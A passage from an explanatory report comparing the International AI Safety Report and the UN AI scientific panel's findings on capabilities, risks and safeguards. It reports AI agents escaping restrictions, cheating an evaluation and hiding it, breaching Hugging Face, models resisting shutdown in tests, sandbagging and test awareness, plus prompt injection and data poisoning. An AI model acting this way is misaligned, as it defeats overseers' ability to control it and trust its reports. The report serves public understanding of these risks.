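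Summit dates set the deadline. The first full edition was originally due in the last quarter of 2024 but came out in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released test results showing that its new model, o3, did far better than any earlier model on several hard tests. In a signed note at the front of *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had thought out of reach, and warned readers that AI had become more capable since the text was finished. The note was a sensible solution, since reopening the chapters would have meant another review, but it also put one person's reading of new company results in front of a text that 96 people had helped to produce.

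### How the editions differ

| | Interim, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors, as stated | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Writers, not counting the chair | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Countries on the advisory panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Organisations on the panel | EU, UN | EU, UN, OECD | EU, UN, OECD |
| Pages before the references | 90 | 229 | 156 |
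| Pages of executive summary | 6 | 10 | 3 |

The first row's total of 96 contributors for 2025 includes the chair, 30 writers, 32 senior advisers and 33 panel members, so about two thirds of them advised on the text and did not write it. The UK government's page for the 2025 edition nevertheless describes it as "written by 100 AI experts", and the International AI Safety Report's release for the 2026 edition again called more than 100 experts its authors. In the 2026 edition itself, Bengio and colleagues put the writing team at just over 30. The advisers' work matters, but agreement among 30 writers is weaker evidence of a consensus in the field than agreement among 100 would be.

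The country missing from the 2026 panel is the United States, which still had a nominee in July 2025.

The second edition is about a third shorter than the first, not counting references, partly because it covers fewer risks. Its executive summary fits on three pages and follows a list of the main developments since the previous edition. The team also published a separate, longer summary for policymakers, meant for officials who want more detail but will not read the full 156 pages. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, it did not need governments' approval. For the 2025 edition, the UK government had the executive summary translated into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the UN's official languages other than English.

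### Plans for a third edition

In early 2025 the UK government said Bengio would stay on as chair for that year, and that Britain would provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". Bengio was still chair when the second edition appeared in February 2026. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have publicly announced a third edition, a successor to Bengio or a permanent home.

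The rules are also due for review. They were written for the interim and first full editions, with an instruction to review them before any further report. The change log on the UK government's page for the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), lists only a new list of panel members in July 2025. The second edition may have followed revised rules published elsewhere, but its readers would have had trouble finding them.

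Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the event page from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and does not mention the Safety Report. The omission is only weak evidence that the Swiss have no plans for the report, because the programme was still open when the page went up in August.

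A third edition in time for Geneva is still possible. If it followed the second edition's schedule, planning would have had to begin around June 2026, and the team may have started without announcing it. The interim edition shows that six months can be enough for a shorter text. But waiting for Geneva would leave about sixteen months between full editions, up from twelve. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes an earlier article in which the report's authors argued that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". A June edition would also come out weeks after the UN Panel's next annual report, due in May, and many of the same officials would have to read both.

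## What the International AI Safety Report has found, 2024 to 2026

The Safety Report team has published its findings in three editions and two Key Updates. The First Key Update covered capabilities and risks. The second covered safeguards and came out on 25 November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). Each publication describes the AI systems available at the time. By late 2026, models could do things that the February 2026 edition had listed as things they could not do.

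### What the systems can do

The interim edition illustrated progress mainly with examples. In 2019 the best language model could not reliably write a coherent paragraph, and five years later the best models held long conversations and wrote short computer programs. The growth rates in the summary were for the resources used to build the models. Each year, developers used about four times as much computing power for training and two and a half times as much data. Experts disagreed about whether continuing to increase these resources would bring further rapid progress.

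Later editions relied more on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) added several scores on the day the First Key Update came out. The table combines these scores with figures from the update and the first full edition.

| Measure | What it tests | Earlier result | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
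| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions at PhD level | 33% (June 2023) | 70% (September 2024), about 85% (October 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software engineering problems | Almost 0% (early 2024) | About 40% (late 2024), over 60% (mid-2025) |
| FrontierMath | Maths problems that take experts hours or days | About 10% (early 2025) | About 25% (October 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from over 100 fields | Under 5% (models from early 2024) | About 26% (August 2025) |
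| 50% time horizon | Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time | 18 minutes (2024) | Over two hours (2025) |

People with a PhD in the relevant subject score about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a level the best models matched in late 2024 and then passed. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) noted that the leading software score had passed 70% after the text was finished, so the published figure was already out of date.

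Some of these scores overstate the models' abilities. The First Key Update cited an analysis that found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' output and SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks, a sign that the models had memorised some of the problems in training. On some reasoning tests, scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. Humanity's Last Exam had a different flaw. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. By late 2026 models had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025.

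The time horizon is closer to a measure of useful work. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete software and reasoning tasks, then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Bengio and colleagues put that length at over two hours in October 2025. Four months later, they led with tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The figure was lower even though AI had not become worse, apparently because it was based on an 80% success rate, which the best systems reached only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The stricter standard is more useful to an official deciding whether to rely on an AI agent, but anyone comparing the two summaries could easily miss the change.

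Bengio and colleagues projected that by 2030, at the current rate of improvement, AI would complete well-defined software tasks lasting several days. By December 2026, models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Progress in mathematics was just as quick. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. The February 2026 edition still listed maths and science problems that need new insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. That entry was out of date about eight months later, when OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, had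 been open since 1991.

The same list included independent projects lasting several days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September 2026 to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One researcher directed the agents, so they were not wholly independent, but the old entry would mislead readers about what agents can now do.

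In 2025 AI did much worse at ordinary office work than at exams. Bengio's team reported that the best agents finished fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer-service simulation, 30% of 175 tasks at an imaginary software firm, and 12% of open-ended web errands such as planning a trip. Studies of programmers had mixed results. Developers at large companies completed 26% more tasks with AI help, while 16 experienced developers, working on code they knew well, took 19% longer with it. The February edition calls the difference between test scores and performance in practical use the "evaluation gap". The low office scores are for agents from mid-2025, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs.

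The same update described AI systems as useful research assistants but "not yet autonomous scientists". A year later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. In its experiments, the model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, although a separate coding agent ran the experiments.

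In January 2025, Bengio and his co-authors wrote that, if trends continued, some models would use roughly 100 times more training computation by the end of 2026 than the largest models of 2023. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, well short of a hundredfold increase. He attributed most of the recent gains to better algorithms. Other companies may have come closer to the forecast, but Anthropic evidently reached the frontier without increasing computation that much.

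### Which risks have evidence behind them

By January 2025 the International AI Safety Report treated scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations as established harms, although it had no reliable statistics on how often AI-generated fakes hurt people. For more speculative risks it relied on laboratory tests, company reports and expert opinion. Asterisks in the reference lists give readers some help in weighing these sources by marking work published by AI companies and preprints with at least half their authors from such companies. The interim and first full editions also list signs of a good source, including clear methods and a fair discussion of objections. A company's test of its own model can meet those criteria even if no outsider can repeat it.

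Evidence that AI could help carry out cyberattacks grew quickly. The May 2024 report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. The January 2025 report said that AI systems had found and exploited some software flaws on their own and, with human help, had discovered a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. But in hacking competitions, models without guidance failed every challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

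According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading models' first-try success rate at turning a known flaw into a working attack rose from under 10% to almost 30% during 2025. AI companies also reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using their models to analyse flaws and write hacking tools. These reports are the closest thing to an incident record, but the companies decide what to publish and can only describe the misuse they notice. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues still thought AI was weak at carrying out a whole attack without human guidance. The following summer, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face with no human attacker directing them.

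The description of one cyber result became more impressive between editions. Bengio's team wrote in October 2025 that an AI system had found 77% of the "synthetic" flaws, meaning ones the organisers had created, in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the February 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues wrote that an agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The descriptions can both be true if the organisers planted the flaws in real programs, but the later one suggests that AI found flaws nobody had known about. Every edition since January 2025 has left open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. Bengio and colleagues did cite a forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would almost certainly make attacks more effective by 2027.

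The evidence on biological weapons came mostly from tests of what models know and how well they give advice. In May 2024, the few available studies did not clearly show that AI helped people more than the internet did. Eight months later, Bengio and his co-authors reported on OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. Evaluators preferred o1's plans for producing biological weapons to plans by experts with a PhD 72% of the time, and OpenAI raised its rating of the risk from low to medium. The company had not tested whether the model helped novices. The model tended to leave crucial safety details out of its laboratory instructions, and even with a good plan, someone without training would still have to do difficult physical work.

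In October 2025 the report added a study in which AI outperformed 94% of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology procedures. It still called the evidence "limited and contested", because many studies lacked peer review or independent replication. Developers put extra safeguards on their models that year because they could not rule out a risk, so the safeguards do not settle whether there is one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) provided a more direct test, but came too late for the second full edition. In this randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but much less so about later ones.

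Loss of control occurs when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The International AI Safety Report had the least direct evidence on this risk. Its main judgement throughout was that the systems of the day lacked the capabilities to pose it. The report found wide disagreement about the future. In January 2025, some experts thought loss of control within several years was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others gave it a modest probability but worried about how severe it would be.

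Bengio's team did change its description of the risk. In January 2025 it called loss-of-control scenarios "hypothetical", citing modest advances in relevant skills such as using computers autonomously and evading oversight. The February 2026 summary no longer uses that word and reports that models had become better at working autonomously and more often found loopholes in tests. The evidence still came mainly from laboratories and theory. The breach at Hugging Face gave later assessors a real incident to study. It does not prove the February judgement wrong, because that judgement concerned AI that people had no clear way to bring back under control.

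Labour markets are easier to observe because governments already track jobs and wages. The first two editions reported that many economists expected new jobs to offset some or all of the jobs lost to automation. By October 2025, Bengio's team could cite several studies that found no discernible effect on total employment or wages. Other studies found falling employment in translation and in occupations where AI could do the work of novices. One suggested that job prospects were worsening for young workers in jobs with heavy AI use.

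The February 2026 edition likewise reports no effect on overall employment and some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. It now gives equal space to economists who expect automation to cut jobs and wages significantly and to those who expect new jobs to replace the old ones. The available statistics can't show which group is right, because firms take time to reorganise around a new technology and employment data from 2025 mostly reflect how employers used earlier, weaker models.

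### How well safeguards work

In 2024 and early 2025 the writers thought that people with moderate skill could usually bypass a model's safeguards. The Second Key Update reported that attackers who had ten tries at "prompt injection", or giving a model inputs designed to defeat its safeguards, succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 7% per try. A casual user might give up at that rate, but an attacker who can automate the attempts has little reason to. The success rate had fallen slightly across models released between April 2024 and July 2025. However, the figures came from developers, and one crowdsourced study collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

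Attackers can also interfere with training. Researchers found that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave when it received a particular prompt, and that larger models were no safer. Such an attack takes little effort compared with checking an enormous dataset for a few hundred bad files.

Because every safeguard has weaknesses, developers combine several, an approach called defence-in-depth. They might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter that checks its answers, and monitor how people use it after release. Three layers that each stopped 90% of attacks would together let through only one in a thousand if they failed independently. Skilled attackers undermine that independence, and the Second Key Update cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several at once.

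Open-weight models lose most of these layers once users download them. Researchers have tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others reversed the effect by training the model further on fewer than 100 examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data seemed more robust, although it worked better against complex skills such as weapons development than against simple ones such as writing offensive text. In November 2025 Bengio's team estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind.

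At least 12 companies had published or announced a Frontier AI Safety Framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. In its framework, each company explains how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they reach a dangerous level of ability. It might restrict access, strengthen security or delay a release. The frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and autonomous behaviour by AI.

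The International AI Safety Report found little evidence that companies' safety frameworks worked. Companies had no clear method for deciding how much risk was acceptable, and many did not connect a model's test results to the harm it might do in the world. Most of the measures were voluntary, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies kept them unevenly, doing best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Governments had begun to turn some of these practices into rules, but most of the rules were too new to judge. More companies had written down a plan, which helps outsiders who want to hold them to it. The report concluded that the overall effect on safety remained uncertain.

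All of these plans depend on tests, and some models behave differently when they are being tested. In October 2025 Bengio's team described a small number of laboratory studies in which models recognised a test and misled the evaluators, for example by doing worse than they could. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Developers can look for warning signs in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But this text does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and a model trained with feedback on it may learn to hide suspicious steps while still misbehaving.

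By the end of 2026, models' suspicion that they were being tested had become a bigger problem. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported on tests of how a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved when it had a chance to act against its developers' intentions. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test. Evaluators can still catch a model that misbehaves despite its suspicion, but good behaviour in these tests is weak evidence of what a model will do when it believes nobody is checking.

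## The United Nations scientific panel and its first reports

The UN Panel has a firmer legal basis than the Safety Report, which grew out of a short statement by the hosts of a summit. The UN General Assembly created the Panel in resolution 79/325, whose twelve numbered paragraphs specify who may serve, what the members must publish and whom they report to. But the Panel had far less time to get started. Its members first met in March 2026 and had to give governments a report by July.

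### What the resolution requires

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of governments or employers. They synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel must give governments one summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". The Panel interprets this as permission to publish briefs "in addition to the annual report", though the phrase could literally mean that the briefs belong inside that report. Under that narrower reading, the Panel would have had to hold back its findings on the OpenAI incident until 2027.

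Members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and may add up to three vice-chairs. They can form any working groups they need and consult outside experts informally. During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed writing four working groups into the text, on capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development. Governments left the choice to the Panel, so it can reorganise as the technology changes, but no subject is guaranteed a place in its work.

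The Panel's co-chairs update the full General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. They also present the annual report at the Global Dialogue, which lasts no more than two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The resolution gives governments no right to approve or amend the Panel's text at either meeting. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which is the closest the resolution comes to linking the Panel's science to a negotiation.

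The preamble to the UN General Assembly's resolution excludes military AI. In a June 2025 draft, negotiators wrote that the resolution itself "focuses on" the non-military domain and does not cover military AI. The final wording also limits "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", which makes it harder for members to argue that a military question is relevant to their work. Members have applied this limit strictly, leaving autonomous weapons out of their first report and considering chemical and biological misuse only outside the military domain. The boundary is hard to draw for general-purpose AI, since a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can probably find them in an army's.

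Governments included no rules of procedure in the resolution, so the Panel's members had to work out for themselves whether to vote or seek consensus, and whether someone who disagreed could publish an objection. The resolution also does not require outside experts to review drafts, provide for replacing a member who resigns, or give the Panel any right to information from AI companies.

### Choosing the members

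Governments could nominate candidates for the panel, but António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, chose whom to recommend. The UN General Assembly told him to publish an open call with criteria and then recommend 40 people, taking account of expertise, geography and gender. He had to give governments' nominees "due consideration" but did not have to choose them. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

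Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must continue to do so. The resolution requires donations to the Panel to be made public, but not members' disclosures. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) later reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies.

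The Assembly received 40 names for 40 seats, so it could only accept or reject the list. It approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, despite American opposition. The other 74 of the UN's 193 members abstained or did not vote. Euronews (2026) reported that Guterres said the Panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity. The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026), who works for the UN's information centre in Washington.

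The members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, the most the rules allow. Eight members are from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. They include computer scientists, doctors, economists, physicists and a philosopher, and almost half are women. The members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs, which met the rule that one come from a developed country and one from a developing country.

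### A report in three months

The Panel prepared its first report in about three months, with one three-day plenary in person and over 60 online meetings. Ressa told reporters at the launch on 1 July that the writing took "about a month and a half", according to a United Nations transcript. The report includes data through May. Even the interim Safety Report, which had a dedicated team of writers, took about six months. The Panel called its text a "Preliminary Report" and promised to update it during the year.

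The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows signs of haste. The Panel describes its members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". The summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the body of the report gives the date as 1940 and limits the claim to the United States. The Panel says monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose by 1,000%, from between 20 and 30 to 423, but that is an increase of at least 1,300%. Several works appear more than once in the list of 386 references. None of these errors affects a main conclusion, but a proper round of outside review would probably have caught them.

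Ressa described the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said 40 members from very different backgrounds could agree only on claims with strong evidence, so the report contains "the minimum we all agree on". However, the report itself claims only a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

### What the Panel found

The report covers seven domains. Each has its own chapter section, with a main conclusion and supporting points.

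| Domain | Main conclusion | One of the figures behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | AI is moving from recognising patterns to reasoning and acting, while tests and rules lag behind | The length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for one purpose bring measurable gains if people and infrastructure are ready for them | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes |
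| Economic implications | AI could bring large gains, but they are not automatic, and nobody knows who will receive them | Forecasts run from under 1% extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output |
| Security, systems and environment | AI agents greatly expand the range of possible attacks, and capabilities are outpacing safeguards | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
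| Human rights, information and democracy | Harm comes mainly from how companies design and deploy systems, not from single outputs | Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves most languages badly, and children face heightened risks | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images made into sexual deepfakes |
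| Management, governance and reliability | Governance measures are fragmented, and few people check whether they work | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist |

The Panel begins with the speed of progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions that the Safety Report also uses, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best models correctly answered about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond and 88% on FrontierMath. The Panel does not treat these scores as proof of usefulness. It repeats the Safety Report's warnings that models may have memorised answers or may recognise when they are being tested, and adds that many tests have become so easy that they cannot distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

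The panel's figures on the concentration of AI were probably more striking to most of the governments it advises. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15% and all other countries have 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models. Bengio recalled that when the co-chairs met the General Assembly on 19 June, governments asked many questions about this divide and about how to keep some control over technology they could not build.

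The UN Panel argues that better access would not close the gap. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but a country that rents foreign models and computing power has little say over how they work or what safeguards they have. Language is one example. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and AI developers serve only a small fraction of them well. Machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak, has turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". (The Panel has some way to go itself. Its own page offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French.)

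The more encouraging results come mostly from tools designed for a particular job. In a randomised trial described by the Panel, which involved nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on maths practice than those without AI. Pupils with a tutoring system that gave hints and worked through problems step by step did 127% better. But better practice results did not necessarily mean that pupils had learned more, because those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse in a later assessment. The tutoring system reduced this harm.

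The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the results could also differ mainly because the studies counted different workers. The American figure is for young workers in particular occupations, while the Panel presents the Danish one as a result for the wider economy.

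The Panel cites research on persuasion in which between 15% and 40% of the claims made by models optimised to persuade were probably misinformation. The false claims changed people's minds as effectively as the true ones. In one laboratory experiment, such a model shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. A real campaign might not achieve the same effect, since voters outside the laboratory also hear from opponents, friends and the news. The Panel also lists cases of fake audio and other interference around elections, but acknowledges that experts dispute AI's role in some of them.

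The Panel's discussion of cybersecurity concentrates on Mythos, an Anthropic model that found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Because attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders can repair, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model. The Panel notes that companies set their own thresholds for such decisions, without standard tests or outside checks.

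Its strongest warning is that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Much of its July evidence on control came from experiments, as did much of the evidence in the Safety Report.

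### How close the report comes to advice

Reporters at the launch repeatedly asked what governments should do, and the co-chairs declined to say. Bengio argued that facts and preferences are different things and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He said that people who had seen the political disputes over IPCC summaries had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa gave the more practical reason that a report without recommendations is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

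Some passages still come close to recommendations. In the section on democracy, the UN Panel says the "most urgent governance shift required" is from policing individual posts to regulating the systems that spread and target them. It writes that companies need legal incentives to build safer products. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, although the panel is itself a UN body. These statements may be sensible, but they depend on judgements about costs, free speech and the role of the state that evidence alone cannot settle.

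### What the Panel could not conclude

The Panel names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether faster work on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive
- how AI will change the number and quality of jobs
- how far AI would help people outside governments to make chemical or biological weapons
- how much energy, water and material AI uses over its full life cycle
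- what effects the AI supply chain has, from mining to discarded hardware
- whether governance instruments work in practice
- how individual conversations with AI add up to effects on society

Some of these gaps should shrink as researchers gather data. For example, economists will eventually see whether productivity rises. Narrowing other gaps depends on companies or governments changing what they measure and disclose. Researchers cannot properly compare the environmental effects of two AI systems if the developers report different information or don't report any.

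The Panel writes that studies show AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and using biological weapons, though it adds that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, which came out five months earlier, had found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. Newer models may well help more, but the Panel should have called the evidence mixed.

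When a reporter asked what would help fill the gaps, Bengio recommended more investment in research outside the companies that build AI. Ressa wanted official statisticians and independent evaluators to have access to company data in a form that protects users' privacy. She also wanted a common standard for environmental reporting.

### The brief on the OpenAI agents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, less than three months after the report. The brief added a real incident to the laboratory evidence on control. It reports that between May and July 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, the agents got past restrictions on what they could do, cheated in an evaluation and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's and Hugging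 Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel relied on disclosures from the two companies, an independent investigation by the AI evaluation group METR, and wider research.

The brief uses the term "loss of control" whenever people cannot be sure of steering, limiting or halting an AI system that acts on its own. Read literally, this could include a case where agents escape their limits and people stop them later. The Panel therefore uses "severe loss of control" for the far worse outcome that most people have in mind. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were in training and tests at the time, but the systems they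 broke into at Hugging Face belonged to a working business.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws two lessons that call for different responses. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), its press release for the brief, says the "immediate lesson" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Better isolation and monitoring would deal with much of that. The more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. An agent may learn to exploit a flaw in how developers score its work (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). If training produces such habits, stronger barriers would contain the agents without correcting them, and a more capable agent might find a way through.

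Weak security and misaligned behaviour were both present, so one incident cannot show how much each contributed. The Panel's case for the more serious concern therefore depends heavily on the wider research. The Panel also finds that greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide its actions, so the problem could grow as models improve, unless developers also get better at training and monitoring them.

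The brief does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but the Panel does not accept this uncertainty as a reason to expect AI to stay controllable. It points out that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. This is correct, though no single success could prove that. The press release is blunter and concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The UN news service's story, reprinted by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), uses "unravelling" in its opening sentence.

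Failures of AI agents can cross company and national borders. The most useful finding for governments may be that no single organisation or country sees enough of these incidents to recognise every pattern. The Panel reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems, for example through incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and presents these methods as options. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who specialises in AI engineering, warned that they might not be enough for agents that are difficult to monitor.

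### After the first brief

In July the UN Panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work, with others possible on subjects such as courts, financial markets and space. The two briefs it has produced so far were on other subjects. The OpenAI incident prompted the first, and the second, in November, was about helping countries build AI capacity. As of early December, the Panel does not appear to have announced any other publication, a set of procedural rules or an outline for its next annual report.

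That report is due in May 2027, ten months after the first. The Panel intends to consult more outside experts and to take account of what governments said in Geneva. It has also offered to take on "new tasks as set by Member States", although the resolution gives governments no explicit power to set them. Taking requests from governments could make the reports more useful, as it did for the ozone panels, but governments could also fill the Panel's schedule with the subjects they are most comfortable with.

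The 2027 report will also matter for the Panel's future. Under the last paragraph of the resolution, the UN General Assembly may decide whether the Panel continues, and on what terms, during a session that opens in September 2027. Members' terms last until February 2029, but governments may judge the Panel on only two annual reports and a few briefs.

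## Which risks and benefits the assessments cover

The chair of the Safety Report has the final say on which subjects it covers. The UN Panel has less freedom, because the General Assembly told it to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and to exclude military uses. Its members choose the subjects within those limits.

### What each body includes

Both full editions of the Safety Report deal with general-purpose AI, so they exclude a system that can only read X-rays. The editions cover different risks. The 2026 edition focuses on "emerging risks" and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues support that focus by citing the declaration governments issued at Bletchley. It singled out misuse, problems of control and cyberattacks as frontier dangers, and separately recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Bengio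 himself argues that careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there.

The 2026 edition counts scams and sexual images made without consent as "emerging" risks, although both are already well documented. Bias can appear in the newest models just as fraud can, so leaving it out seems to owe as much to the division of labour with the UN Panel as to any difference between the risks. Even people close to the project can be unsure which risks it covers. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that the edition reviews the concentration of power, but the contents page lists no section on it.

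The UN Panel has a much broader subject. The July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promises a "balanced" analysis, which it defines as evaluating data without undue optimism or pessimism, so it need not give good and bad news equal space. The Panel focuses mainly on general-purpose AI but also covers narrower tools, and it limits itself to some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel suggests other topics it could take up, such as open-source software and AI's ethical and linguistic implications.

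| Subject | Safety Report, 2025 | Safety Report, 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Briefly, and only outside the military domain |
| Jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and privacy | Yes | Outside its focus | Yes, as human rights issues |
| Environment | Yes | Outside its focus | Yes, but the evidence is too thin for firm conclusions |
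| Copyright | Yes | Outside its focus | In passing |

The Panel does not fully cover the topics the Safety Report dropped. The Guardian's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* reports that the 2025 edition warned that data centres' water use could pose a "substantial threat to the environment and the human right to water", but noted a shortage of data. A year and a half later, the Panel still found no standard way to measure AI's environmental effects. It mentions copyright only as something investors want clarified and as a question for later study. Neither assessment currently offers much help to a government deciding whether developers may train models on copyrighted books.

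Covering more domains also leaves less room for each. The Panel's main text, including its summary, covers seven domains in 39 pages. Bengio and colleagues devote about eight pages to loss of control and another seven to biological and chemical risks.

Salvaggio observes that the Panel draws its examples of harm mostly from large language models and its examples of benefit from other kinds of AI. A government cannot simply weigh these harms against these benefits, because it could restrict chatbots and still use a tool that screens for eye disease. Some of the examples of benefit do involve generative AI, such as the maths tutor in the Turkish trial. The Panel does explain the difference between these kinds of AI, and it considers narrow tools easier to govern where mistakes are dangerous.

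### Three views of what should come first

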